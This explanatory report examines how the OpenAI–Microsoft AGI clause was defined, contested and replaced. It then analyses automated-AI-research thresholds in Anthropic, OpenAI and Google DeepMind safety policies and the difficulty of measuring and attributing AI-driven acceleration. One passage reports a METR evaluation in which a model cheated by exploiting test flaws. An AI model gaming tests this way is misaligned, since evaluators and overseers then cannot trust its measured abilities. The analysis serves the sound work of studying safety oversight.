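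The effect on safety also depends on the size of the pledge. Under the illustrative function, a firm with profits of 2% of GWP would pay about 10% of those profits. In the example race, that raises the winner's safety only from 0.40 to 0.43, even though the distributor would receive hundreds of billions of dollars.

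## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's contract with the AI developer OpenAI gave Microsoft rights that would end or shrink once OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). A profit threshold like the one in the Windfall Clause takes effect only after a developer has earned the money. The AGI clause avoided that delay by tying the change to the event itself, but the companies then had to agree on what counted as AGI and who would decide, and they changed their answers three times in seven years.

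### A definition taken from a charter

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the definition of AGI to OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter was a statement of aims, so nobody's income depended on what "most" meant. That changed in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI" technology. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (Techyes, 2026) reproduces the contract's definition, which is the charter's phrase in the singular.

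In RAND's terms, the companies had a measure but no metric. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that many jobs have no clear economic value, and that it may be impossible to test a system's performance at work before anyone deploys it. For example, a system might draft better contracts than most lawyers, but the country might still require a lawyer to sign them. The definition also covers physical work such as nursing and plumbing, so a system confined to computers might fail it even if it did everything else well.

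OpenAI addressed these difficulties by giving the decision to its nonprofit board. VentureBeat reported, from OpenAI's own description, that the board would determine when the company had attained AGI and that Microsoft's licences would not cover any such system. If the board decided that a system was AGI, OpenAI could withhold it or license it to somebody else, and Microsoft would lose access to the most valuable technology it had helped fund.

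The board had less of a financial stake in the decision than this suggests. OpenAI (2019) announced, when it set up its for-profit arm, that only a minority of directors could hold stakes in that arm, and that those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But the directors still ran the organisation that would gain from a declaration, and Microsoft's main remedy would have been a lawsuit. Some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Futurism summarises, but the company was so far behind in AI in 2019 that it agreed anyway.

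Microsoft, which had the most to lose if OpenAI's board declared AGI, later gained some influence over who sat on that board. In November 2023, the directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days, after which several of them resigned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some proposed replacements and approved others (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). OpenAI's chairman testified that the outgoing board had formally made the appointments.

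### The cap on returns and the $100 billion figure

OpenAI's for-profit arm also capped what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds and negotiated the cap separately with each investor. Microsoft was not part of the first round, as Fortune (2019) noted, so the 100-times cap never applied to it. In 2021, Altman said the cap was down to single digits, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*.

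Documents from Musk's lawsuit are consistent with that remark. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion on investments of $13 billion, or about seven times the amount invested. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the same target from Microsoft's planning documents.

The cap then became part of the definition of AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, about $100 billion. This wording comes from press accounts of documents that OpenAI gave to investors, and the accounts differ on how it fitted the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the profits as a condition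 in addition to outperforming people. Futurism describes a separate status called "sufficient AGI", which OpenAI could declare in addition to AGI.

The $100 billion profit threshold is a poor test for general AI because a company could earn that much without building it. Apple earned more than that before tax in 2024 alone. OpenAI's figure was a total over any number of years, so a successful chatbot maker could reach it in a decade at $10 billion a year. General AI could also have arrived years before the profits did, since OpenAI was losing money when the report appeared and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

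The phrase "able to generate" might have shortened the delay, because OpenAI could have relied on a forecast instead of waiting for the accounts. But OpenAI would have made the forecast itself, and it stood to gain from a declaration. A company raising money also already has reason to forecast high profits. The threshold may also have risen each year, if the contract tied AGI to the investors' entitlement instead of a fixed sum. From 2025, Microsoft's target was due to rise by 20% a year, plus inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. Without the inflation adjustment, five such increases turn $92 billion into $229 billion.

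Each side thus stood to gain from a different definition of AGI. OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent that surpassed an advanced human programmer. Programming is a small part of economically valuable work, so this would have been a generous reading of the charter. Nadella dismissed AGI claims as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test was whether the world economy grew at 10% a year. OpenAI could have built a system far better than any programmer long before the economy grew that fast.

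### An expert panel

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so OpenAI's board would no longer make the final decision (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, and the old arrangement seemed to give OpenAI a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights (Fortune, 2025).

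The same agreement reduced the effect of declaring AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including rights to models built after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until verification, and Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last until AGI.

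Most of these consequences still favoured OpenAI. The revenue share was about 20%, according to Reuters, so on revenue of $20 billion, a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI $4 billion a year. Microsoft would have lost less than that, because it now owned about 27% of OpenAI, which gave it a claim on about $1.1 billion of the saving. Its stake was worth about $135 billion, so if verified AGI had raised OpenAI's value by only 10%, Microsoft would have gained $13.5 billion on paper. A declaration would also have lifted the limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI itself with OpenAI's technology.

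OpenAI's announcement did not name the panel's members or say how they would vote, what evidence they would use, or how long they could take. The panel would verify OpenAI's declaration but had no stated power to make one itself, so it could reject a false declaration but could not act if OpenAI reached AGI and did not declare it. OpenAI was unlikely to stay silent while a declaration would save it money. Repeated premature declarations were a greater danger. If a panel wrongly accepted one premature declaration in ten, and its errors were independent, OpenAI would have a 41% chance of getting at least one accepted in five attempts. Requiring OpenAI to wait a year after each rejection would have slowed these attempts.

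In February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding that included up to $50 billion from Amazon. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the funding had not changed the contractual definition of AGI or the process for determining it (OpenAI, 2026). The statement did not repeat the definition.

Part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI may also have depended on AGI. *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (Reuters, 2026) relays an anonymously sourced report that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion later, and that the second part could depend on an AGI milestone or a stock market listing. GeekWire found that the contract Amazon filed with regulators lists the milestone but blacks out its definition. Altman said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which seems to rule out a clause like Microsoft's but would be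 consistent with a payment that starts at AGI.

PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon had invested the full amount by the end of July 2026, although OpenAI had not gone public. Amazon gave no reason. The contract also let Amazon buy the remaining shares at any time, so the payment does not show that OpenAI had met the hidden milestone. If that milestone was AGI, outsiders cannot tell whether it has already been met.

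### A date and a ceiling

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI trigger. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2026), OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI models. That share had been 20%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

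Who gained from the fixed date depends on how soon a panel would have verified AGI. The old payments would have continued until verification, whereas the new ones have about 4.7 years to run if "through 2030" means to the end of that year. If the chance of verification were the same each year, a chance of about 21% would have made the old payments last 4.7 years on average. Microsoft gained from the change if the true chance was higher, and OpenAI gained if it was lower. Revenue growth and the cap on payments would both raise this break-even point. If AGI was near, as Altman had publicly said, OpenAI gave up something valuable. It received other things in return, including permission to sell all its products through any cloud provider.

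The payment cap also partly replaces the old trigger. If general AI greatly increased OpenAI's revenue, payments would end early, much as they would have under the AGI clause, but nobody would have to decide whether the system was general AI. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has $40 billion left to pay under the cap. At 20% of revenue, it would finish paying after earning $200 billion. That would take four years if revenue were $50 billion a year, but only one if general AI had raised it to $200 billion a year.

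### The four triggers compared

A calendar date is not a test for general AI, so its entries in the table describe the effects of using the date in place of the event.

| Trigger | Misses | False triggers | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | Unlikely, because OpenAI gains from a declaration | Likely, given a vague definition | Declaring early, or threatening to; influencing who joins the board |
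| Profits of about $100 billion | Likely for years after the event if the developer loses money or reinvests | Possible for any very successful company | Optimistic forecasts, or spending that delays profits |
| Expert panel | Possible if the panel is very cautious or OpenAI makes no declaration | Less likely than with the board | Choosing favourable experts, tests or timing; repeated declarations |
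| Calendar date | Certain if general AI arrives earlier | Certain if general AI arrives later or never | Moving revenue past the date |

The board's discretion to declare AGI gave OpenAI a bargaining position, even though OpenAI gave up the clause without using it. Microsoft had to take the threat of a declaration seriously because the definition was so loose. A profit figure leaves less room for such threats once the accounts are complete.

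Other industries have moved towards triggers that are harder to dispute. Reuters cites catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what their agreement covered, and such bonds have since shifted towards simple measurements such as wind speed at a named place. In biotechnology, a buyer may owe a further payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. Approval is also an expert judgement, but the agency follows an established procedure and decides on many drugs, so both companies can study its record, whereas a panel on AGI would have had no earlier cases.

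### What the panel would have faced

OpenAI gave up the clause without using it, so only a hypothetical case can show what the panel would have had to resolve. Suppose OpenAI declares AGI because of a new model's results on a benchmark made up entirely of puzzles that people can solve. The benchmark's organisers publish two scores for the model on the same day, 60% and 98%.

In this example, the scores differ because they come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. Microsoft relies on the lower score, which comes from a standard harness that the organisers use for every company's models. OpenAI relies on the higher score, which comes from a harness it designed to help the model keep track of a long task.

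With a pass mark of 90%, a panel's verdict would have depended on which harness it chose, and the contract gives some support to either choice. Its definition refers to a "system", and customers use a model together with the software around it, which favours using the higher score. But the definition also requires the system to be highly autonomous. If the software helps keep track of the task, a panel might reasonably want to know how well the model performs without help designed by its maker.

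Neither score measures economically valuable work, so the panel would also have needed an argument connecting puzzle scores to performance at work. Higher puzzle scores may have correlated with better work among earlier, weaker systems, but nobody would know whether the correlation held near 100%. The risk that a correlation breaks down at extreme values is called extremal Goodhart.

Fixing the test in advance would not have been easy either. Experts who chose their tests in October 2025, when the companies agreed on the panel, could not have included any benchmark released later. Experts who chose later would have been setting the standard after the fact, with billions of dollars depending on their choice.

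A larger panel would have helped only with errors that the experts did not share. If each of five experts has a 20% chance of being wrong, and they err independently, a majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. But experts who read the same ambiguous definition and the same two scores would not err independently. If all five relied on the wrong harness, the majority would be wrong too.

### Why the companies kept renegotiating

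Economists have a theory of contracts that leave important matters unsettled. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Oliver Hart and John Moore, 1988) considers a buyer and a seller who agree now on a trade that may take place later. In the meantime, events determine what the goods are worth to the buyer and what they cost the seller. Both parties learn these amounts but cannot prove them to a court, so the contract cannot make the trade depend on them directly. It can set prices for trading and for not trading, and the parties can revise those terms once they learn the value and the cost.

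This arrangement discourages investment. Suppose the seller can spend $10 million on equipment that raises the joint gain from trade by $16 million, and that later bargaining splits the gain evenly. The seller gets back only $8 million and so does not invest, although the buyer and seller together would have been $6 million better off. Microsoft had a similar reason for concern, because it was paying for research whose most valuable result could fall outside its licence, and OpenAI would decide when that happened.

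Hart and Moore assume that both parties can see what has happened. Microsoft was in a fairly good position to see, since the 2023 agreement let it place 20 engineers inside OpenAI. But the two companies could examine the same system and still disagree about whether it was AGI. Their later paper, *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), fits this problem better. In its model, people judge an outcome by what the contract led them to expect. When the terms leave room for interpretation, each side expects the reading that favours it, feels cheated if it gets less, and then cooperates grudgingly. Rigid terms, such as a fixed end date, cause fewer grievances but may fit the eventual circumstances badly.

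The timing can be shown with a standard calculation from the economics of lawsuits. Let *V* be the amount that a successful declaration would transfer from Microsoft to OpenAI, and let *L* be the cost of a dispute to each side. OpenAI thinks that the declaration would succeed with probability *p*, and Microsoft puts the probability at *q*. OpenAI will settle for anything above *pV* − *L*, and Microsoft will pay anything up to *qV* + *L*. They can therefore reach a settlement only if

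(*p* − *q*)*V* ≤ 2*L*.

With *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.4 and *L* = $1 billion, the companies can settle as long as *V* is no more than $10 billion. Revenue payments of $4 billion a year would exceed that after two and a half years. In 2019, the stakes were so small and distant that better wording was hardly worth the trouble. The companies had more reason to renegotiate as OpenAI's revenue grew, but waiting until a system was ready could have left them too far apart to agree. The best time to replace a vague trigger is therefore after the event has begun to matter to both sides but before either has a particular system to argue about.

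AGI was only part of the reason for the renegotiations. In October 2025, OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for a new corporate structure. In April 2026, according to The Decoder, citing The Information, the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would violate their contract. Foley (2026) observes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft seemed to be approving what was already happening. The companies had planned for AGI but had foreseen little else about their business, and the AGI clause was one of several things they could trade when they met to address what they had missed.

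Replacing the clause benefited both companies. They exchanged an uncertain right for terms they both preferred, and they avoided a lawsuit over the term "AGI", which neither could define. A trigger that two parties plan to revise can still be useful, because it determines what each side can demand in the meantime.

The clause failed in its original purpose, which was to keep AGI out of a commercial licence. When the partnership began, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI would not license even pre-AGI technology if doing so conflicted with its mission. By October 2025, Microsoft had rights to models built after AGI. Renegotiation protects those who take part in it, and the public was not a party to the contract, although OpenAI said it was building AGI for the public's benefit.

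### What became of the profit cap

The same problem is more serious with the cap on returns, because the cap's main beneficiary was a charity. Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to meet every investor's target, according to David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk. The nonprofit had its own target of $6.08 billion, based on a contribution of intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. It would also receive whatever remained once every target was met.

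In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on everything above a threshold and received 26% of the company. According to OpenAI, all shareholders now share proportionally in any increase in the company's value.

Whether the nonprofit gained from the new terms depends on how much the company eventually earns. If OpenAI had paid out *W* billion dollars under the 2023 targets, with *W* above 275, the nonprofit would have received *W* − 269 billion. With its present stake, it would receive 0.26*W* billion. The old terms are better for the nonprofit when *W* exceeds about 363. But the targets were due to rise by 20% a year. If this applied to all of them, five increases would have raised the break-even point to about $904 billion.

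| Total paid out | Nonprofit's share under the 2023 targets | The same after five increases of 20% | With 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $31 billion | $7 billion or less | $78 billion |
| $852 billion | $583 billion | $183 billion | $222 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $4.33 trillion | $1.30 trillion |

The middle row uses OpenAI's reported valuation in May 2026. The comparison leaves out later investors' claims and the possibility that OpenAI could not have raised as much money with the cap in place. It still shows that the nonprofit did better in the modest cases and gave up the most in the extreme one, which the cap was meant for. Because the cap was a matter of arithmetic, the excess could go to the nonprofit without anyone having to recognise general AI. However, the people in charge could renegotiate the cap before there was any excess.

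The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, approved the new structure after nearly a year of discussions. Musk argued in court that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. The Information reported that the judge told the jury this was not a technical case and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. In May 2026, the jurors found that Musk had waited too long to bring his claims, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). The trial made the contract's definition of AGI public but produced no ruling on what the definition meant.

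## Thresholds for automated AI research in developers' safety policies

Under the AGI clause, OpenAI stood to gain by declaring that it had built general AI. AI developers' safety policies create the opposite incentive, because they commit a company to adding certain safeguards once its systems reach a given level of capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy.

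Many of the capability levels concern specific dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, but another concerns AI research itself. If AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI, each generation could speed up the development of the next, and the other dangers might arrive before anyone had prepared for them. Nobody has seen this process begin, and safeguards added after it begins could come too late.

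The threshold for this event is an incentive metric because crossing it is expensive. The developer may have to protect its models against theft by governments, monitor its own staff more closely or postpone a release. A low reading therefore saves the developer money, and the developer does the measuring itself, mostly with data that outsiders cannot see. It also has some reason to want a high reading, since a company whose AI does its own research may impress investors and recruits, but it can advertise that research in a blog post without formally crossing the threshold.

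### Anthropic's wording and its revisions

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has defined its threshold in more detail than OpenAI or Google and has revised it repeatedly. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains two tests, and meeting either is enough. The replacement test is met if Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The acceleration test is met if automation has dramatically sped up AI progress.

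The acceleration test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities. The rate must be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration if it continues.

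Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective compute", which combines the two, grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerates effective scaling |
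| 2.2, May 2025 | Two thresholds: AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher; and AI R&D-5, two average years of growth in effective compute within one year |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI could replace the whole research staff, or progress is double the rate expected without AI's help |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be double the fastest extended rate seen without AI's help |

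In October 2024, Anthropic had a single threshold for AI research. By May 2025 it had split this in two and put a number on the threshold for faster progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) estimated that between 2018 and 2024 training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, with better algorithms adding a factor of 2.8 and improvements made after training another factor of 3. Together these make about 35-fold a year. The threshold was two years of growth at that rate in a single year, or 35² = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The last factor was an informal estimate. If it had been 2 instead of 3, the baseline would have been about 24-fold a year and the threshold about 550-fold instead of 1,225-fold.

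The February 2026 version, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), kept the period from 2018 to 2024 but dropped the calculation. Readers then pointed out that its wording could mean either doubling the pace of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier because progress also depends on computing power. In April, Anthropic specified the pace of progress and replaced the historical baseline with the rate that would be expected without significant contributions from AI. Anthropic (2026) said this did not significantly change the policy's substance, although the policy's changelog lists "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

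The July revision clarified a case that the April wording had left ambiguous. Suppose computing power stops growing, while AI tools raise the yearly gain from better algorithms from threefold to ninefold. Effective compute still grows ninefold a year, as it did when computing power and algorithms each contributed a threefold gain. Without AI it would have grown only threefold, so AI has doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. This could have crossed the threshold under the April wording, but it does not under the July wording because overall progress is no faster than before.

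Anthropic reasons that the trend may continue if a slowdown elsewhere keeps offsetting the help from AI, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. That is a fair reading of the purpose, but it makes the result depend on the supply of chips. If computing power started growing threefold a year again, effective compute would grow 27-fold, one and a half times the old pace, with no change in the AI systems. The stolen model would also be just as useful to a thief with plenty of chips either way. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

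### What crossing the threshold requires

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. At the AI R&D-5 threshold, Anthropic required at least enough security to stop state-level adversaries from stealing a model. It also expected to require an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had identified and reduced the risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The AI R&D-4 threshold called for weaker security and the same kind of written case.

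The February rewrite moved state-level security into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. At the threshold, Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, improve its internal attempts to break its safeguards, and publish risk reports with outside review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes this plan as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in a published roadmap. Anthropic (2026), explaining the rewrite, calls the roadmap's contents public goals and not hard commitments. It had already launched the security research projects by April, so crossing the threshold would not have required it to start them.

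Anthropic must still delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model beyond the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Anthropic must then match those measures, delaying if necessary. Neither requirement applies in a close race where one competitor lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in that case, but would not be required to pause.

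A footnote in the 2025 version made an exception to the old promise, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. To use the exception, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. The rewrite based the policy on the reasoning behind this exception, although Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

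The rewrite also changed the likely error when evidence is unclear, from a false trigger to a missed crossing. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. The current version treats the automated research threshold as met when Anthropic determines that a model has met it. The words "expect" and "plausible" in the acceleration test somewhat reduce the risk of a miss, because Anthropic does not need to wait for a full year of doubled progress or prove its cause.

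Outside checks also depend partly on Anthropic's own finding that a model has crossed the threshold. The company must obtain an external review when a risk report covers such a model and has significant redactions. An outsider would be most useful before that finding, in deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees its mission, has been able to request a review in other cases, which partly closes this gap.

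### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires such safeguards during development. For AI research, a model reaches High if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

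The Critical level's leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". Its lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how many months "several" is. It also argues that both indicators come too late. If "several" means four months, a company moving at five times the old pace will have made 20 months of progress at the old rate before the lagging indicator is met.

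Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when developers' use of it has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level when it can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security at each level, but says the whole field must adopt the stronger of the two standards.

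Google does not say how much acceleration counts as substantial, and the acceleration level can be triggered only after the acceleration has happened. Google plans to use evidence of its own progress as well as tests. It argues that outsiders may work harder than Google to extract dangerous biological knowledge from a model, but are unlikely to work harder than Google at AI research, so its own records should be a good guide to what the model can do. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it leaves the best evidence with the company that bears the burden if the threshold is crossed. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

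All three companies' policies let requirements change in response to what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google may accept security that matches what others apply to similar models. A company can therefore correctly find that its systems have crossed a threshold and still have to do less than the policy seemed to require.

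### Choosing a baseline

A claim that AI progress has doubled in speed needs a baseline speed for comparison. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI capabilities. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year.

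The ratio of 1.9 is just short of a doubling. An extra point a year would have crossed that threshold, and an estimated trend in benchmark scores can easily be off by that much. Even a ratio of 2.5 would not have shown what caused the acceleration. Developers were also spending more on computing power and had begun training models to reason at length before answering, so people could have produced the whole acceleration without help from AI.

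The result also depends on where the baseline starts. By September 2026, Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Compared with that period, recent progress has not accelerated, so the ratio is about 1, whereas the other baseline gives 1.9. A doubling of the newer trend would require about 28 points a year.

Anthropic's wording is meant to settle this by limiting the baseline to periods without significant contributions from AI. But identifying those periods requires deciding when AI's contributions became significant, which is part of what the threshold is meant to determine. If AI was already helping a great deal in 2025, the baseline is about 8 points a year. If its help became significant only in 2026, the baseline includes the faster progress of 2025 and the threshold nearly doubles. A company that wants a low reading would prefer the later date, and could defend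 it honestly, since early AI tools were often less useful than they seemed.

The requirement that the baseline cover three model generations also lets Anthropic choose which years to count. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out over about four years, but developers now release new models every few months. Three recent generations could fall within a short period of unusually fast progress, which would then set the standard for all later years. Anthropic could prevent this by naming the baseline years and the index now, before it knows which choice it would prefer.

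### Measuring progress

Whether the pace of AI progress has doubled can depend on the scale used to measure it. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 4 hours in one year and from 4 to 16 in the next. The pace quadrupled if measured in hours gained (3, then 12) but stayed the same if measured in doublings (two each year). Any steady exponential trend would therefore trigger a threshold based on hours. Anthropic's effective compute example avoids this problem by treating growth as multiplication, but Anthropic's current wording refers to "aggregate capabilities" and does not name a scale.

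Measurement can also go wrong within a single test. In June 2026, METR reported a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The strictest scoring gave the lowest figure. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three figures exceed that limit.

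Suppose the best model a year earlier had a horizon of 2 hours and the normal pace was two doublings a year, so the trigger is four. A rise to 11.3 hours is 2.5 doublings, which is well below the trigger. Rises to 71 hours and 270 hours are 5.1 and 7.1 doublings, which are both above it. The decision about cheating would therefore determine whether the company had crossed the threshold, even though the model was the same.

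Developers can reasonably score an attempt in different ways when a model exploits a flaw in the test. The model has not done the task, so the attempt should count as a failure if the purpose is to measure useful research work. But the model might have completed the task honestly if the flaw had not been there, and counting the attempt as a failure would then understate its ability. A developer, like METR, could set the scoring rule before testing, but it would have to anticipate forms of cheating that it had not yet seen.

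### Attributing the change to AI

Even a well-measured doubling crosses Anthropic's threshold only if automation plausibly caused much of it. Anthropic's ninefold example suggests how much AI would have to contribute. If computing power keeps growing threefold a year, 81-fold growth requires algorithms to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. Since 27 = 3³, the pace of algorithmic progress has to triple for the overall pace to double. If computing power grew 27-fold and algorithms still improved threefold, the overall pace would double without any contribution from AI, and the threshold would not be met.

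Companies have started to publish figures on AI's share of their research. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of automation in its own research and development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But in a September system card, the document it publishes with a new model, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

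The two findings are compatible. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, and that the rest takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is then

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

With *s* = 0.26, the speed-up is only 1.35 even if AI finishes its share instantly. Doubling the speed would require AI to do at least half the work instantly. The formula is crude, because Claude may also help with work that it does not lead, and Anthropic's 26% may not correspond to 26% of the time. Researchers can also try experiments that they would have skipped if automation had not made them easier. Still, the formula explains how the index could rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months without much change in the pace of progress.

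The index is also hard to check because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model might give too much credit to work that resembles its own, or a change of model might shift the ratings even if the work stayed the same. Outside researchers could rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. That would test whether the index measures who leads the work, which people can observe now, but not whether any particular value predicts runaway progress.

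A randomised trial is the standard way to measure what a tool contributes. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

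This result is dated because the programmers used models from early 2025. They were also experts working on familiar code, so the result may not have held for other work even then. Its lesson about self-assessment still matters, because a company that asked its staff how much AI was helping could be wrong about whether it was helping or hindering them.

METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI instead sped programmers up, but the results were harder to interpret. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among programmers who returned from the first trial (range 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less among new recruits (range 15% less to 9% more). Many programmers left out of the trial tasks they were no longer willing to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thought the true speed-up was likely to be larger.

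The comparison needed for attribution therefore becomes harder to make as AI becomes more useful. Developers could have collected years of clean baseline data when AI contributed little, but few had a reason to pay for it then. A company could still ask some teams to work without the newest models for a month at a time, but this would set it back in a race with competitors. Even a good trial would measure only how fast people complete tasks, and Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

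### The case for setting thresholds early

Despite these problems, Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that developers should not wait to make commitments until they understand the event better. An if-then commitment states that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer must delay the model if they are not ready. People who disagree about when or whether dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Sceptics expect such a commitment to restrict them little, because they don't expect any model to cross the threshold.

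Karnofsky calls the capabilities that trigger such commitments tripwires. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he offered rough candidates without waiting for a settled science of measurement, and expected others to improve them. This approach suits safeguards that take years to build, since a company can start work on security against governments long before it knows exactly when it will need that security.

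Some evidence suggests that early thresholds change what companies do. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It activated the corresponding safeguards in May 2025 and kept using them despite uncertainty about whether its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy.

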